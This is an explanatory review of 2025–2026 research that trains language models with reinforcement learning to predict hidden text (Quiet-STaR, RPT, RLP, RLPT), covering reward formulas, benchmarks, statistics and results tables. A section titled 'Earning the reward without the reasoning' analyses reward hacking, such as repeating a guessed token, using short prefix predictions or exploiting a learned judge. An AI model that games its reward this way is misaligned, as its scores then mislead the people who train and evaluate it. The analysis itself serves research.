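# Reinforcement learning on predicting held-out text: its effects on reasoning, question answering, later fine-tuning and writing

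## What does it mean to reward a model for predicting hidden text, and what would count as a benefit elsewhere?

Reinforcement learning on held-out text is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give the model only the first part of a passage of ordinary writing. The model writes out its reasoning about what comes next and earns a reward if that reasoning leads to a good prediction of the real continuation. In 2025 several groups tried this with hidden text of different lengths: the next word or piece of a word in Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) and Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective (RLP), the next sentence in Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data (RLPT), and a whole chapter of a book in Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI). Predicting hidden text is of little use in itself, so the main question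 is whether the training improves other work, from competition mathematics to storytelling.

### How language models ordinarily learn

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns next-token prediction. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, and training adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. Formally, training maximises the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities over the whole text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who introduced RPT, illustrate the task with a physics passage that opens "Electric force grows with charge", where the next token is "size". If training raises the model's probability for "size" from 0.2 to 0.8, the log-probability rises from about −1.6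 to about −0.2. The model writes no text before it produces the probabilities. Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to a model that has already been pretrained.

Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, still one token at a time. A short round of this just before reinforcement learning is called a cold start. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a numerical reward for each. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, distinguish two sources of this reward: a second model trained on human preferences, and a program that compares the response with a reference answer. Using the program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The responses usually include a chain of thought, which is reasoning that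 the model writes before it answers. RLVR typically grades only the final answer, but it also makes reasoning that tends to come before right answers more likely.

Most of the 2025 studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares a model's responses to the same prompt. The model responds to each prompt several times, eight in both RPT and RLPT, with enough randomness that the responses differ. Suppose two of the eight are right and earn 1, while the other six are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right responses are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO then makes every token in the two right responses, including the reasoning, somewhat more probable, and every token in the other six somewhat less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that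 prompt.

### Hidden text as an answer key

RLVR is limited by the supply of questions with checkable answers. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the standard collections, which has 7,500 training problems. By contrast, Li and colleagues split one billion tokens of ordinary web text into 23 million sentences and had nine million exercises left after dropping sentences that were too short, too long or too deep into a document. Training covered only 6% of the data. No one had to label the exercises, because the answer to each is the text removed from the passage.

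The continuation is absent from the prompt, but the model may well have seen the same page during pretraining, in which case it can recall the text instead of reasoning. Also, unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer, a sentence that begins "we can go over some" might continue with "examples", "steps" or "methods" (a trained RPT model lists these candidates in a transcript that Dong and colleagues print), and only one of them is in the text. A sensible prediction can therefore earn no reward and a lucky one can earn full reward. Each example presumably gives a noisier training signal than a mathematics problem does, and the hope is that the quantity of examples makes up for it.

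### Quiet-STaR and its reward

The idea dates back to at least 2024, when *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues) trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to write a short thought after every token of web text. An earlier method, STaR, had a model write rationales for the questions in curated question-and-answer datasets and trained it on the rationales that led to the right answer. Quiet-STaR had the model predict the text that followed instead of answering questions.

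During training, the model first generated candidate thoughts at every position in the passage, in parallel. A small added network then blended the prediction made after each thought with the prediction made without it, because an untrained model's thoughts mostly make its predictions worse. The reward for each thought was the log-probability of the next few real tokens given that thought, minus the average over all the thoughts sampled at the same position. Training made thoughts that scored above this average more likely. It also included an ordinary next-token prediction loss alongside the reward.

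Training on mathematical web pages, without any training on the tests themselves, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 5.9% to 10.9%, and its score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 36.3% to 47.2%. Training on general web text raised the scores to only 8.1% and 42.6%. On average, the thoughts did little to improve the prediction of an arbitrary token, and they helped mainly with difficult ones. Zelikman and colleagues give the example of "the person is run-", after which "ing" is so likely that further thought can hardly help. Some scores also fell again later in training, and the method took a lot of computation because the model had to generate many tokens for every token of text. To reduce this, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trained the model in stages back to ordinary next-token prediction, with no written thoughts at the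 end.

Dong and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that rewarding helpful thoughts encourages a model to simply repeat the target token in its thought. If the thought is just "size" written over and over, the model then predicts "size" with near certainty, and when that guess is right it gets a large reward without any reasoning. RPT therefore gives a reward of 1 for an exactly correct prediction and 0 for anything else. Dong and colleagues claim this problem exists in their discussion of related work, but do not measure it there. An exact-match reward removes the bonus for repeating a guess, but still rewards correct guesses made without reasoning. It also does not distinguish near misses from other wrong predictions. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) returned to a graded reward, which compares the prediction after a thought with a prediction made without one.

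### What would count as a benefit

Training a model to predict hidden tokens should make it better at predicting them, so a benefit elsewhere means an improvement on tasks outside that training. The studies offer evidence on mathematics and reasoning tests, general question answering, performance after further training, and, much more thinly, long-form or creative writing. Performance after further training is arguably what developers care about most, since a pretrained model normally goes through post-training before anyone uses it. The choice of comparison matters as much as the score, because extra training on good text can help a model whatever the method. The fair comparison is usually the same starting model after continued pretraining on the same text.

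Five of the tests are mathematical. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with about 1,000 test problems. MATH-500 has 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH collection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a few university students, one who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition with whole-number answers; the 2025 edition, AIME25, has 30 problems. AMC23 draws on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the round before AIME. Minerva Math contains university-level problems in mathematics and science.

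The others are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder version with ten options and more college-level problems, on which writing out a chain of thought clearly helps. The full test has 12,032 questions in 14 areas, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions across 285 disciplines. GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen because two experts answered them correctly while most skilled non-experts did not (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

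The answers on all nine tests end in a letter, a number or a short expression that a program can check. This format was chosen for MMLU because free-form writing is notoriously hard to evaluate. The checker for MATH grades only what is inside a special box command, so a model that solves the problem but omits the box gets no credit, and a model can raise its score just by learning to use the box. A better score on any of these tests also does not show whether the model can write a better chapter.

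### How to read the scores

Papers use the percent sign for both percentage points and relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 55% can be reported as 5% or 10%. The headline gain for RLP on a small model, 19%, is relative, with an average rising from 30.32 to 36.03, or 5.7 points. The headline gain for RLPT on a larger model, 4.6%, is in points (56.89 to 61.47) and would be 8% in relative terms. The baselines also differ, because the RLP figure is a gain over the untouched starting model and the RLPT figure is a gain over continued pretraining. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use both conventions in one abstract, where a science average that rises "by 23%" goes from 34.51 to 57.26, which is 23 points, or 66% in relative terms.

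The 30.32 average is the mean of one mathematics figure and two science figures. Both science figures come from the same three tests, scored in two ways, so science counts double. The mathematics figure equals the sum of five test scores divided by six. Dividing by five instead raises the overall averages to 31.9 and 38.1 but leaves the relative gain at 19%, so the error matters little here. Still, comparing such an average with one from another paper requires checking what went into it.

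Scores also depend on how the model produces its answers. In greedy scoring, it takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives one fixed answer per question. In sampled scoring, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually answering each question several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Hatamizadeh and colleagues and Li and colleagues both estimate it from eight samples on the mathematics tests and four on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. With n samples of which c are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Two right answers in eight give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 79%. The difference between greedy and sampled scores can be large. A 12-billion-parameter model after RLP got 39.90 on GPQA-Diamond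 with greedy scoring and 48.86 with sampled scoring.

Finally, a score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 43% to 57%. Dong and colleagues used a 200-question test to see how RPT affects later fine-tuning. On the full MMLU, the standard error at 50% is 0.4 points. On AIME25, where each question is worth 3.3 points, it is 9 points at 50% and still 4 points at 5%, which is about what the smallest models score. Researchers also sometimes use only part of a test. Dong and colleagues' subject scores on MMLU-Pro are all multiples of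 half a point, which suggests that they used 200 questions per subject, or 2,800 in total.

If two models' scores are independent and each has a standard error of 3.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 5 points and must reach nearly 10 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The required gap is smaller when both models answer the same questions, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. Miller recommends comparing them question by question; with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, a gap of 7 points is enough. This requires each model's result on every question, which a table of averages does not contain.

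Sampling several answers per question reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, with questions spread evenly from easy to hard, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of answers removes more than two-thirds of it. Greedy scoring doesn't solve the problem, because removing the randomness from the answers can increase the variation between questions. The formula also doesn't account for training, and scores will differ further if the same model is trained twice with different random seeds.

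## How did the studies turn ordinary text into a reward?

RPT, RLP and RLPT differ in how much text they hide and how they score the prediction. A short physics passage that Dong and colleagues use to illustrate RPT can illustrate all three. It begins "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared", identifies this rule as Coulomb's law in the second sentence, and then discusses what the law explains.

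### RPT: matching the next token exactly

In RPT, the model sees "Electric force grows with charge" and has to predict the next token, " size" (the space belongs to the token). The prompt asks it to reason step by step and to put its prediction inside a box command. A program takes whatever is in the last box and compares it with the hidden text byte by byte. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte. Write y for the prediction, l for its length in bytes and x for the real continuation. The reward is:

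r = 1 if y is identical to the first l bytes of x and a token of x ends at byte l; otherwise r = 0.

Suppose the next two tokens in the text are " size" and " and". Predicting " size" earns a reward of 1, and so does " size and", because it ends where the second token ends. Predicting " siz" earns 0 because it ends inside a token. "size" without its leading space also earns 0, which is why the prompt includes a warning that a token may begin with a space. " magnitude" earns 0 even though it means nearly the same thing as " size".

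Dong and colleagues call this a prefix-matching reward. They compare bytes so that the program can also score predictions that span several tokens or are not single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Predicting a single token is still the safest strategy, because a longer prediction earns no more and can only be right if its first token is right.

Many tokens are so predictable that reasoning about them wastes computation, so Dong and colleagues removed the positions with low entropy before training. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is (H = −Σ p log p). They ran a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, over the text and calculated the entropy of its 16 most probable next tokens at each position. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 2.77 when all 16 are. Dong and colleagues do not give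 the cut-off they used in training, but Li and colleagues used 1.0 when they reproduced the method for comparison.

High entropy means the small model is unsure of the next word, but reasoning won't necessarily help predict that word. A position where the writer could have chosen several different words passes the filter just as easily as one that contains the result of a calculation.

At each remaining position, the model writes eight responses, and GRPO makes the successful ones more probable. Dong and colleagues also tried three other rewards. One checks only the first token of the prediction. Another gives a wrong token a small reward equal to the probability the model assigned to it, and a third does the same but only when at least one of the eight responses is right. They report comparable performance with all of them but give no scores.

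### RLP: how much a thought raises the probability

RLP can use the same hidden token, but it doesn't check an answer. The model writes a thought, and the training program then reads off the probability that the model gives to the real next token after the context and the thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues define the reward for a thought c as:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log q(x | context)

Here x is the real next token, p is the model in training, and q is a slowly updated copy of that model, which predicts the token without any thought. A thought earns a positive reward if the model's prediction after it is better than the copy's.

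Suppose the copy gives " size" a probability of 0.20. One thought is that the sentence is about quantities, so a word for the amount of charge is likely. This thought raises the probability to 0.50, so its reward is log(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92. Another thought is that the sentence is about to end. This one lowers the probability to 0.10, so its reward is log(0.10/0.20), or about −0.69.

The algorithm then compares the thoughts with each other, much as GRPO does. For G thoughts with an average reward of r̄, the advantage of thought i is:

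A(i) = G/(G − 1) × (r(i) − r̄)

The factor G/(G − 1) corrects for including each thought's own reward in the average. For the two thoughts above, the average is about 0.11 and the factor is 2, so the advantages are about +1.61 and −1.61. In the experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts per position, each up to 2,048 tokens long.

The update trains the model only on the tokens of the thoughts. It raises the probability of every token in the first thought and lowers the probability of every token in the second, with a limit on how far one step can move them. It treats the reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly train the model to give " size" a higher probability after a particular thought. The method also leaves out the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which Quiet-STaR kept. The RLP paper's introduction mentions interleaving the two kinds of training, but its method section states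 twice that there is no such loss. However, the same network writes the thoughts and makes the predictions, so a change to one can still affect the other.

The slow copy starts out identical to the model. After each training step it moves 0.1% of the way towards the model's current weights:

copy ← 0.999 × copy + 0.001 × model

Several of the RLP runs lasted 200 steps, after which the starting weights still made up 82% of the copy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind, and that a copy with no lag would push the rewards towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

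In the published formulas, however, the copy does not affect what the model learns. All the thoughts at one position share the same no-thought term, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. In the example, the advantage of +1.61 is log(0.50/0.10), and it would be the same if the copy had given " size" a probability of 0.05 or 0.60. The advantage therefore compares the log-probability of the real token after each thought with the average for the other thoughts, which is essentially the Quiet-STaR reward applied to a single token.

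Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested four update speeds for the copy. Average benchmark scores ranged from 38.82 to 39.54, and they cite the highest as support for their choice of 0.999. If their code follows the published algorithm, those differences can only be noise.

Training therefore also ignores whether a thought helped at all. If every thought at a position makes the prediction worse than no thought, the least harmful ones still become more probable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example on the project's web page, with four thoughts whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The last has an advantage of +0.33 despite its negative reward. They correctly point out that shifting probability towards it raises the expected reward, from −0.550 to −0.528 after one update. Over many updates, the thoughts may become useful. But the model has to write a thought every time, so it never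 learns to skip thinking where it doesn't help.

RLP could in principle score every token in a document, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues scored only one random position in each to save computation. A 200-step run with 512 documents per step therefore scored about 102,000 hidden tokens, although the model processed 170 million tokens of text. They call the reward "dense", which is fair in that every sampled thought gets its own graded score, but most of the text serves only as context.

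### RLPT: a judge compares sentences

RLPT hides a whole sentence. The model is given the sentence about electric force, reasons, and then predicts the next sentence. The real one is "This is Coulomb's Law." (Li and colleagues would have dropped this sentence from their training data because it is shorter than 16 tokens, but it shows how the reward works.) A predicted sentence would almost never match the real one exactly, so a second language model judges the prediction. In the version of the paper published at the ACL conference in 2026, the judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

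The judge receives the prediction and several sentences of the real continuation, but not the text that came before. It is prompted to check whether the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the continuation. The prediction may use different wording, but it may not simplify or summarise. The reward is 1 if the judge finds that the meaning matches and 0 if not. So "This relationship is known as Coulomb's law" should earn 1, while "The force can attract or repel" should earn 0, even though it is true and would fit in a physics textbook.

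Predicting a sentence can require more work than predicting a token. In an example from Li and colleagues, the context is a partly solved puzzle in which five pupils each guess a total number of legs. The solution has just shown that the right total leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. To predict the next sentence, the trained model worked out the remainder for all five guesses and found that only 82 fits. The real sentence gives the same conclusion in different words. The hidden sentence here is close to an ordinary mathematics answer, but much web text has no sentence like this. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that the model has to write several responses even when the text contains little to reason about.

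**Strict and prefix rewards.** At first, Li and colleagues required the prediction to have the same meaning as the next sentence and nothing more. This was too rigid. Suppose the model predicts "This is Coulomb's law, which explains how charged objects interact". The prediction is right, but it covers two sentences of the original, so the strict reward is 0. Li and colleagues explain in the first version of the paper, from September 2025, that sentences hold very uneven amounts of information: one may be a single formula and another the full solution to part of a problem. (They call the resulting errors false positives, although rejecting a good prediction is a false negative.)

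The prefix reward, adapted from RPT, accepts a prediction that matches the beginning of the continuation, wherever the prediction stops. In both versions of the paper, it led to higher training rewards and better benchmark scores than the strict reward. It also reduced the number of prompts on which all eight responses failed. The prefix reward only fixes mismatches in length, which limits the improvement.

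Failures were still common. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the chart showing the share of prompts on which every response failed has an axis from 70% to 100%, so at each point in the run, apparently at least two-thirds of the sentences gave no training signal.

**From the first version to the ACL version.** The September 2025 version trained on two tasks. Next-segment reasoning is the task described above. In middle-segment reasoning, the model sees the sentences on both sides of a gap and fills in the missing one. For the physics passage, it would see the sentence about electric force and the one about what the law explains, and would have to supply "This is Coulomb's Law." The later sentence makes this easier, since it shows that something has just been introduced. With λ as a weight between 0 and 1, the training objective was:

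expected reward on next segments + λ × expected reward on middle segments

The ACL version kept only the next-sentence task, and Li and colleagues do not explain why they dropped the other. They also changed the starting models and named the judge, which the first version left unnamed. The first version added selected question-and-answer data to strengthen mathematical reasoning, while the ACL version describes a single sample of one billion tokens of web text. The ACL version also added a comparison with continued pretraining. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Both versions used the prefix reward. Both also began with a cold start, because a base model needs some ability to follow instructions before it can attempt the task.

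### Starting models and training text

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT (ACL version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Text | OmniMATH: 4,428 competition problems with solutions | Six separate collections, from OmniMATH to web pages, and a general pretraining mix | Web text, including Wikipedia and scientific writing |
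| Amount | 1,000 steps of 256 positions | 170 million tokens per collection; 1 billion of the mix; 250 million for the 12B model | 512 steps of 1,024 sentences |
| Hidden text | Next token or run of tokens, at uncertain positions | One random token per document | Next sentence |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Longest response | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

Dong and colleagues present RPT as a way to use the vast supply of unlabelled text, but their only training data was OmniMATH, a set of competition problems and worked solutions from the Art of Problem Solving website and similar sources. At 256 positions per step, 1,000 steps come to 256,000 positions, or about 58 per problem. In maths problems and solutions, the next token often depends on a calculation, so the experiment does not show what RPT would do with news articles or novels.

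The starting model matters just as much. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate long chains of thought written by a stronger model. RPT therefore began with a model that could already reason through mathematics problems and trained it on more mathematics. Dong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and leave general text and ordinary base models to future work.

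Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from base models instead, partly in response to this. They also applied RLP to unfinished checkpoints of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, NVIDIA's own model. The main experiment used a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion of the planned 20 trillion tokens, and another used one trained on only 4 trillion. Their text was more varied than OmniMATH, but some of it was still far from raw web text. Three of the six collections, including OmniMATH, are reasoning datasets of the kind used for supervised fine-tuning. The other three are general-purpose text from academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages, although the paper describes the web collection as question-and-answer pairs.

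RLPT comes closest to training on general web text. However, its cold start used 100,000 instruction-following examples from Tencent's internal data, so the Qwen models were no longer plain base models when reinforcement learning began. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had been through extensive post-training before the cold start.

All three methods scored a fairly small amount of hidden text. RPT used 256,000 positions, RLP used about 102,000 in its shorter runs and roughly 600,000 in its longer ones, and RLPT used 524,000 sentences. This is far more than the 7,500 training problems in MATH, but a tiny fraction of what a model reads in pretraining, so these runs don't show whether the benefits would continue to grow over a whole corpus.

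### Did the models get better at prediction?

Dong and colleagues held out 200 OmniMATH samples and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. They grouped the positions by the entropy of the starting model's predictions, with thresholds of 0.5 for easy, 1.0 for medium and 1.5 for hard. Even the easy group leaves out tokens the starting model is nearly certain about, so the measured accuracies are well below the accuracy on all tokens.

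| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary prediction | 41.90 | 30.03 | 20.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ordinary prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions much less accurate. On the easy group, the starting model was right 41.6% of the time when it gave its most probable token, but only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned and boxed an answer. Training raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Of that 41.8-point rise, 38.3 points were needed just to match the starting model's accuracy without reasoning. The gain over that baseline was 3.5 points on the easy group, 4.1 on the medium and 3.3 on the hard.

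The starting score was probably very low more because the task was unfamiliar than because of the model's reasoning. Dong and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt on the untrained model, and single-answer accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%. They trained with the lowest-scoring version. With the best version, at least one of eight attempts was right 19% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the version they used. Still, no prompt came close to 41.6%, so the model needed some kind of training to do the task.

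The gain of 3 to 4 points is hard to interpret because the held-out samples come from the same collection as the training data, OmniMATH. Extra training on that collection by ordinary next-token prediction would presumably also make a model better at predicting it. Dong and colleagues trained such a model for their fine-tuning experiment but do not report its next-token accuracy. The RPT model also uses thousands of tokens of reasoning for each prediction, while the baseline uses none. They report that the RPT model matched the average accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model more than twice its size, when the larger model used ordinary next-token prediction.

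Accuracy was still rising when they stopped training. They measured it at six points between 100 and 1,200 steps and fitted the curve P(C) = A/C^α + P*, where C is training compute, P(C) is accuracy and P* is the level the curve approaches. The close fit is weak evidence about what would happen with ten or a hundred times more training, because a curve with three adjustable parameters will usually come close to six points that rise smoothly.

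Dong and colleagues also counted keywords in 200 responses that the RPT model wrote while predicting tokens and 200 that the starting model wrote while solving problems. The RPT model used the keywords they associate with forming hypotheses 161.8% more often. But those keywords are "probably" and "something like", which anyone would use more often when guessing than when solving a problem.

For RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the real tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. After RLP, the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 5.83 to 4.48 on a set of Wikipedia articles and from 2.91 to 2.36 on Nemotron-CrossThink, one of the reasoning collections used for training. The researchers credit the model's thoughts for the improvement,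 but their description doesn't make clear whether the model wrote thoughts during this test, or whether the base model had the same opportunity. Their table also has no figures for continued pretraining. The result still suggests that RLP did not damage ordinary language modelling, which was one reason for the test.

Li and colleagues show that the RLPT reward rose steadily during training, but they do not report accuracy on held-out sentences. Their evidence that the training worked comes from the benchmarks.

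### Earning the reward without the reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Each team discusses a different form of it.

Dong and colleagues worry about learned judges and argue that an exact-match rule minimises the risk. But this rule still rewards correct guesses made without reasoning, and these could be frequent. On the easy positions, a model that ignored its reasoning and answered with the token it would have predicted anyway would be right about 41.6% of the time.

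The objection to rewarding helpful thoughts, that a model can just repeat a guessed token, seems weaker for RLP because the model writes the thought before the real token is revealed. Suppose the real token is " size", and the model repeats it in one thought out of five and some other word in the other four. If repeating a word raises its probability to 0.90, and a wrong guess leaves " size" with 0.01, the average log-probability of the real token is about −3.7. Without a thought, at a probability of 0.20, it is −1.6. Blind repetition does worse on average because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Naming a token after working it out can still earn a reward, as it should. In the illustration on the project page, the thought states that plants make food with energy from the sun, then names the hidden word, "sunlight".

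The thoughts RLP produces may be less specific. Hatamizadeh and colleagues print one for a news story about a school ornament competition, cut off just after "The four winning classes will". The thought describes what should come next, a detail about prizes or display in a neutral news tone, but includes no specific word. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them consistently relevant and grammatical. This rules out gibberish but does not show that the reasoning caused the better predictions.

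Hatamizadeh and colleagues also consider whether a model could raise its reward by making the slow copy worse, so that its own predictions look better by comparison. They answer that the copy changes only by following the model, so the model would have to get worse first and would lose reward. This answer is incomplete because a model could get worse at predicting when it doesn't generate a thought first, yet stay just as good when it does. But the copy's prediction cancels out of the advantages, so making the copy worse wouldn't benefit the model anyway.

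RLPT is the most exposed of the three to reward hacking, because its reward depends on another model's opinion. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation and warn that it could restrict how far the method scales. The prefix rule may make reward hacking possible, since a short, safe prediction can match the beginning of many continuations. The ban on simplifying and summarising, which was not in the first version of the judge's prompt, may help to prevent this. When Li and colleagues replaced the judge, gpt-oss-120b, with each of two smaller models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, the average benchmark scores after 128 steps were within about 0.6 points of the original judge's score, so the method doesn't seem to need a strong judge. However, they did not report how often any of the judges agreed with human readers, so we don't know how many of the rewards were deserved.

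## How much do scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests rise?

Scores rose on most tests, but the size of the rise depends on what the trained model is compared with. RLP raised a small model's scores by about 1 point in mathematics and 7 to 8 points in general knowledge compared with continued pretraining on the same text. RLPT raised the scores of three models by roughly 4 to 5 points in both subjects over the same baseline. RPT raised scores on two general tests by 2 to 3 points over the model it started from. All of these scores were measured before any post-training.

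### Mathematics

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same one billion tokens of general text with RLP and, separately, with continued pretraining. For two larger models and an early checkpoint, they report only the scores without and with RLP, shown in that order in the table and joined by an arrow. All the mathematics scores come from sampled answers.

| RLP | 1.7B, untouched | 1.7B, continued pretraining | 1.7B, RLP | 14B | 12B | 12B, early checkpoint |
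|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 2.25 | 3.96 | 5.02 | – | – | – |
| AMC23 | 25.94 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 55.94 → 57.81 | 70.63 → 57.19 | 22.81 → 37.81 |
| GSM8K | 54.16 | 72.85 | 74.48 | 90.36 → 94.04 | 72.31 → 85.98 | 29.56 → 81.42 |
| MATH-500 | 48.45 | 57.52 | 58.48 | 78.81 → 81.15 | 79.95 → 78.68 | 30.15 → 62.38 |
| Minerva Math | 15.30 | 19.03 | 21.19 | 37.96 → 40.26 | 22.61 → 39.48 | 5.19 → 18.93 |
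| MMLU, greedy | 50.08 | 41.95 | 56.14 | 76.56 → 80.59 | 54.12 → 78.76 | 11.59 → 13.10 |
| MMLU, sampled | 44.85 | 40.00 | 52.18 | 74.03 → 79.31 | 48.01 → 79.48 | 8.73 → 20.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, greedy | 28.17 | 27.81 | 34.62 | 59.20 → 65.53 | 24.16 → 53.13 | 4.93 → 6.11 |
| MMLU-Pro, sampled | 23.95 | 24.61 | 30.80 | 54.00 → 61.75 | 27.13 → 55.76 | 2.66 → 7.50 |
| GPQA-Diamond, greedy | 25.25 | 26.26 | 28.28 | 44.44 → 48.15 | 25.25 → 39.90 | 9.10 → 11.20 |
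| GPQA-Diamond, sampled | 27.52 | 24.75 | 27.02 | 40.40 → 44.70 | 22.47 → 48.86 | 5.68 → 7.70 |

On the five mathematics tests, the 1.7B model averaged 29.2 before further training and 38.1 after RLP, a rise of nearly 9 points. Continued pretraining on the same text produced almost nine-tenths of that rise, reaching 36.9. RLP's average lead over continued pretraining is therefore 1.2 points, with no lead on AMC23 and at most 2.2 points on any test. On MATH-500, the lead is 1.0 point. A score near 58% on that test has a standard error of 2.2 points with one answer per problem, and averaging eight answers per problem might cut that by a third. This experiment does not clearly show that RLP improves mathematics scores more than continued pretraining does.

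Li and colleagues found a larger difference with RLPT. In the 2026 experiments in the next table, the continued-pretraining and RLPT versions of each model went through the same cold start, so comparing them is fair in that respect. The difference between RLPT and the untouched model also includes the effect of the cold start. The last two rows come from the September 2025 version of the paper, which had no continued pretraining to compare with.

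| RLPT | AIME25 | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untouched | 3.75 | 25.94 | 58.89 | 46.88 | 11.21 | 41.97 | 21.73 | 23.36 | 29.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, continued pretraining | 3.75 | 28.75 | 75.55 | 61.08 | 24.31 | 58.26 | 37.49 | 18.43 | 38.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLPT | 7.08 | 35.00 | 77.20 | 66.45 | 26.06 | 61.28 | 41.68 | 26.01 | 42.59 |
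| Qwen3-8B, untouched | 6.67 | 45.00 | 79.37 | 64.63 | 25.74 | 48.93 | 42.11 | 30.56 | 42.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, continued pretraining | 17.50 | 58.75 | 87.56 | 80.95 | 38.88 | 75.25 | 60.54 | 35.73 | 56.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLPT | 19.58 | 68.75 | 90.17 | 85.75 | 41.08 | 78.81 | 65.08 | 42.55 | 61.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untouched | 1.67 | 22.19 | 68.16 | 42.05 | 14.20 | 61.93 | 36.79 | 26.26 | 34.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, continued pretraining | 1.25 | 18.13 | 67.71 | 42.00 | 12.91 | 57.46 | 33.55 | 17.55 | 31.32 |
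| Llama-3.2-3B, RLPT | 0.83 | 25.94 | 72.33 | 48.50 | 18.06 | 62.36 | 38.50 | 20.83 | 35.92 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025), cold start only | 21.9 | 65.9 | – | 83.6 | 38.2 | 77.8 | 59.7 | 31.3 | – |
| Qwen3-4B (2025), RLPT | 27.2 | 77.1 | – | 87.4 | 40.1 | 80.8 | 64.8 | 39.4 | – |

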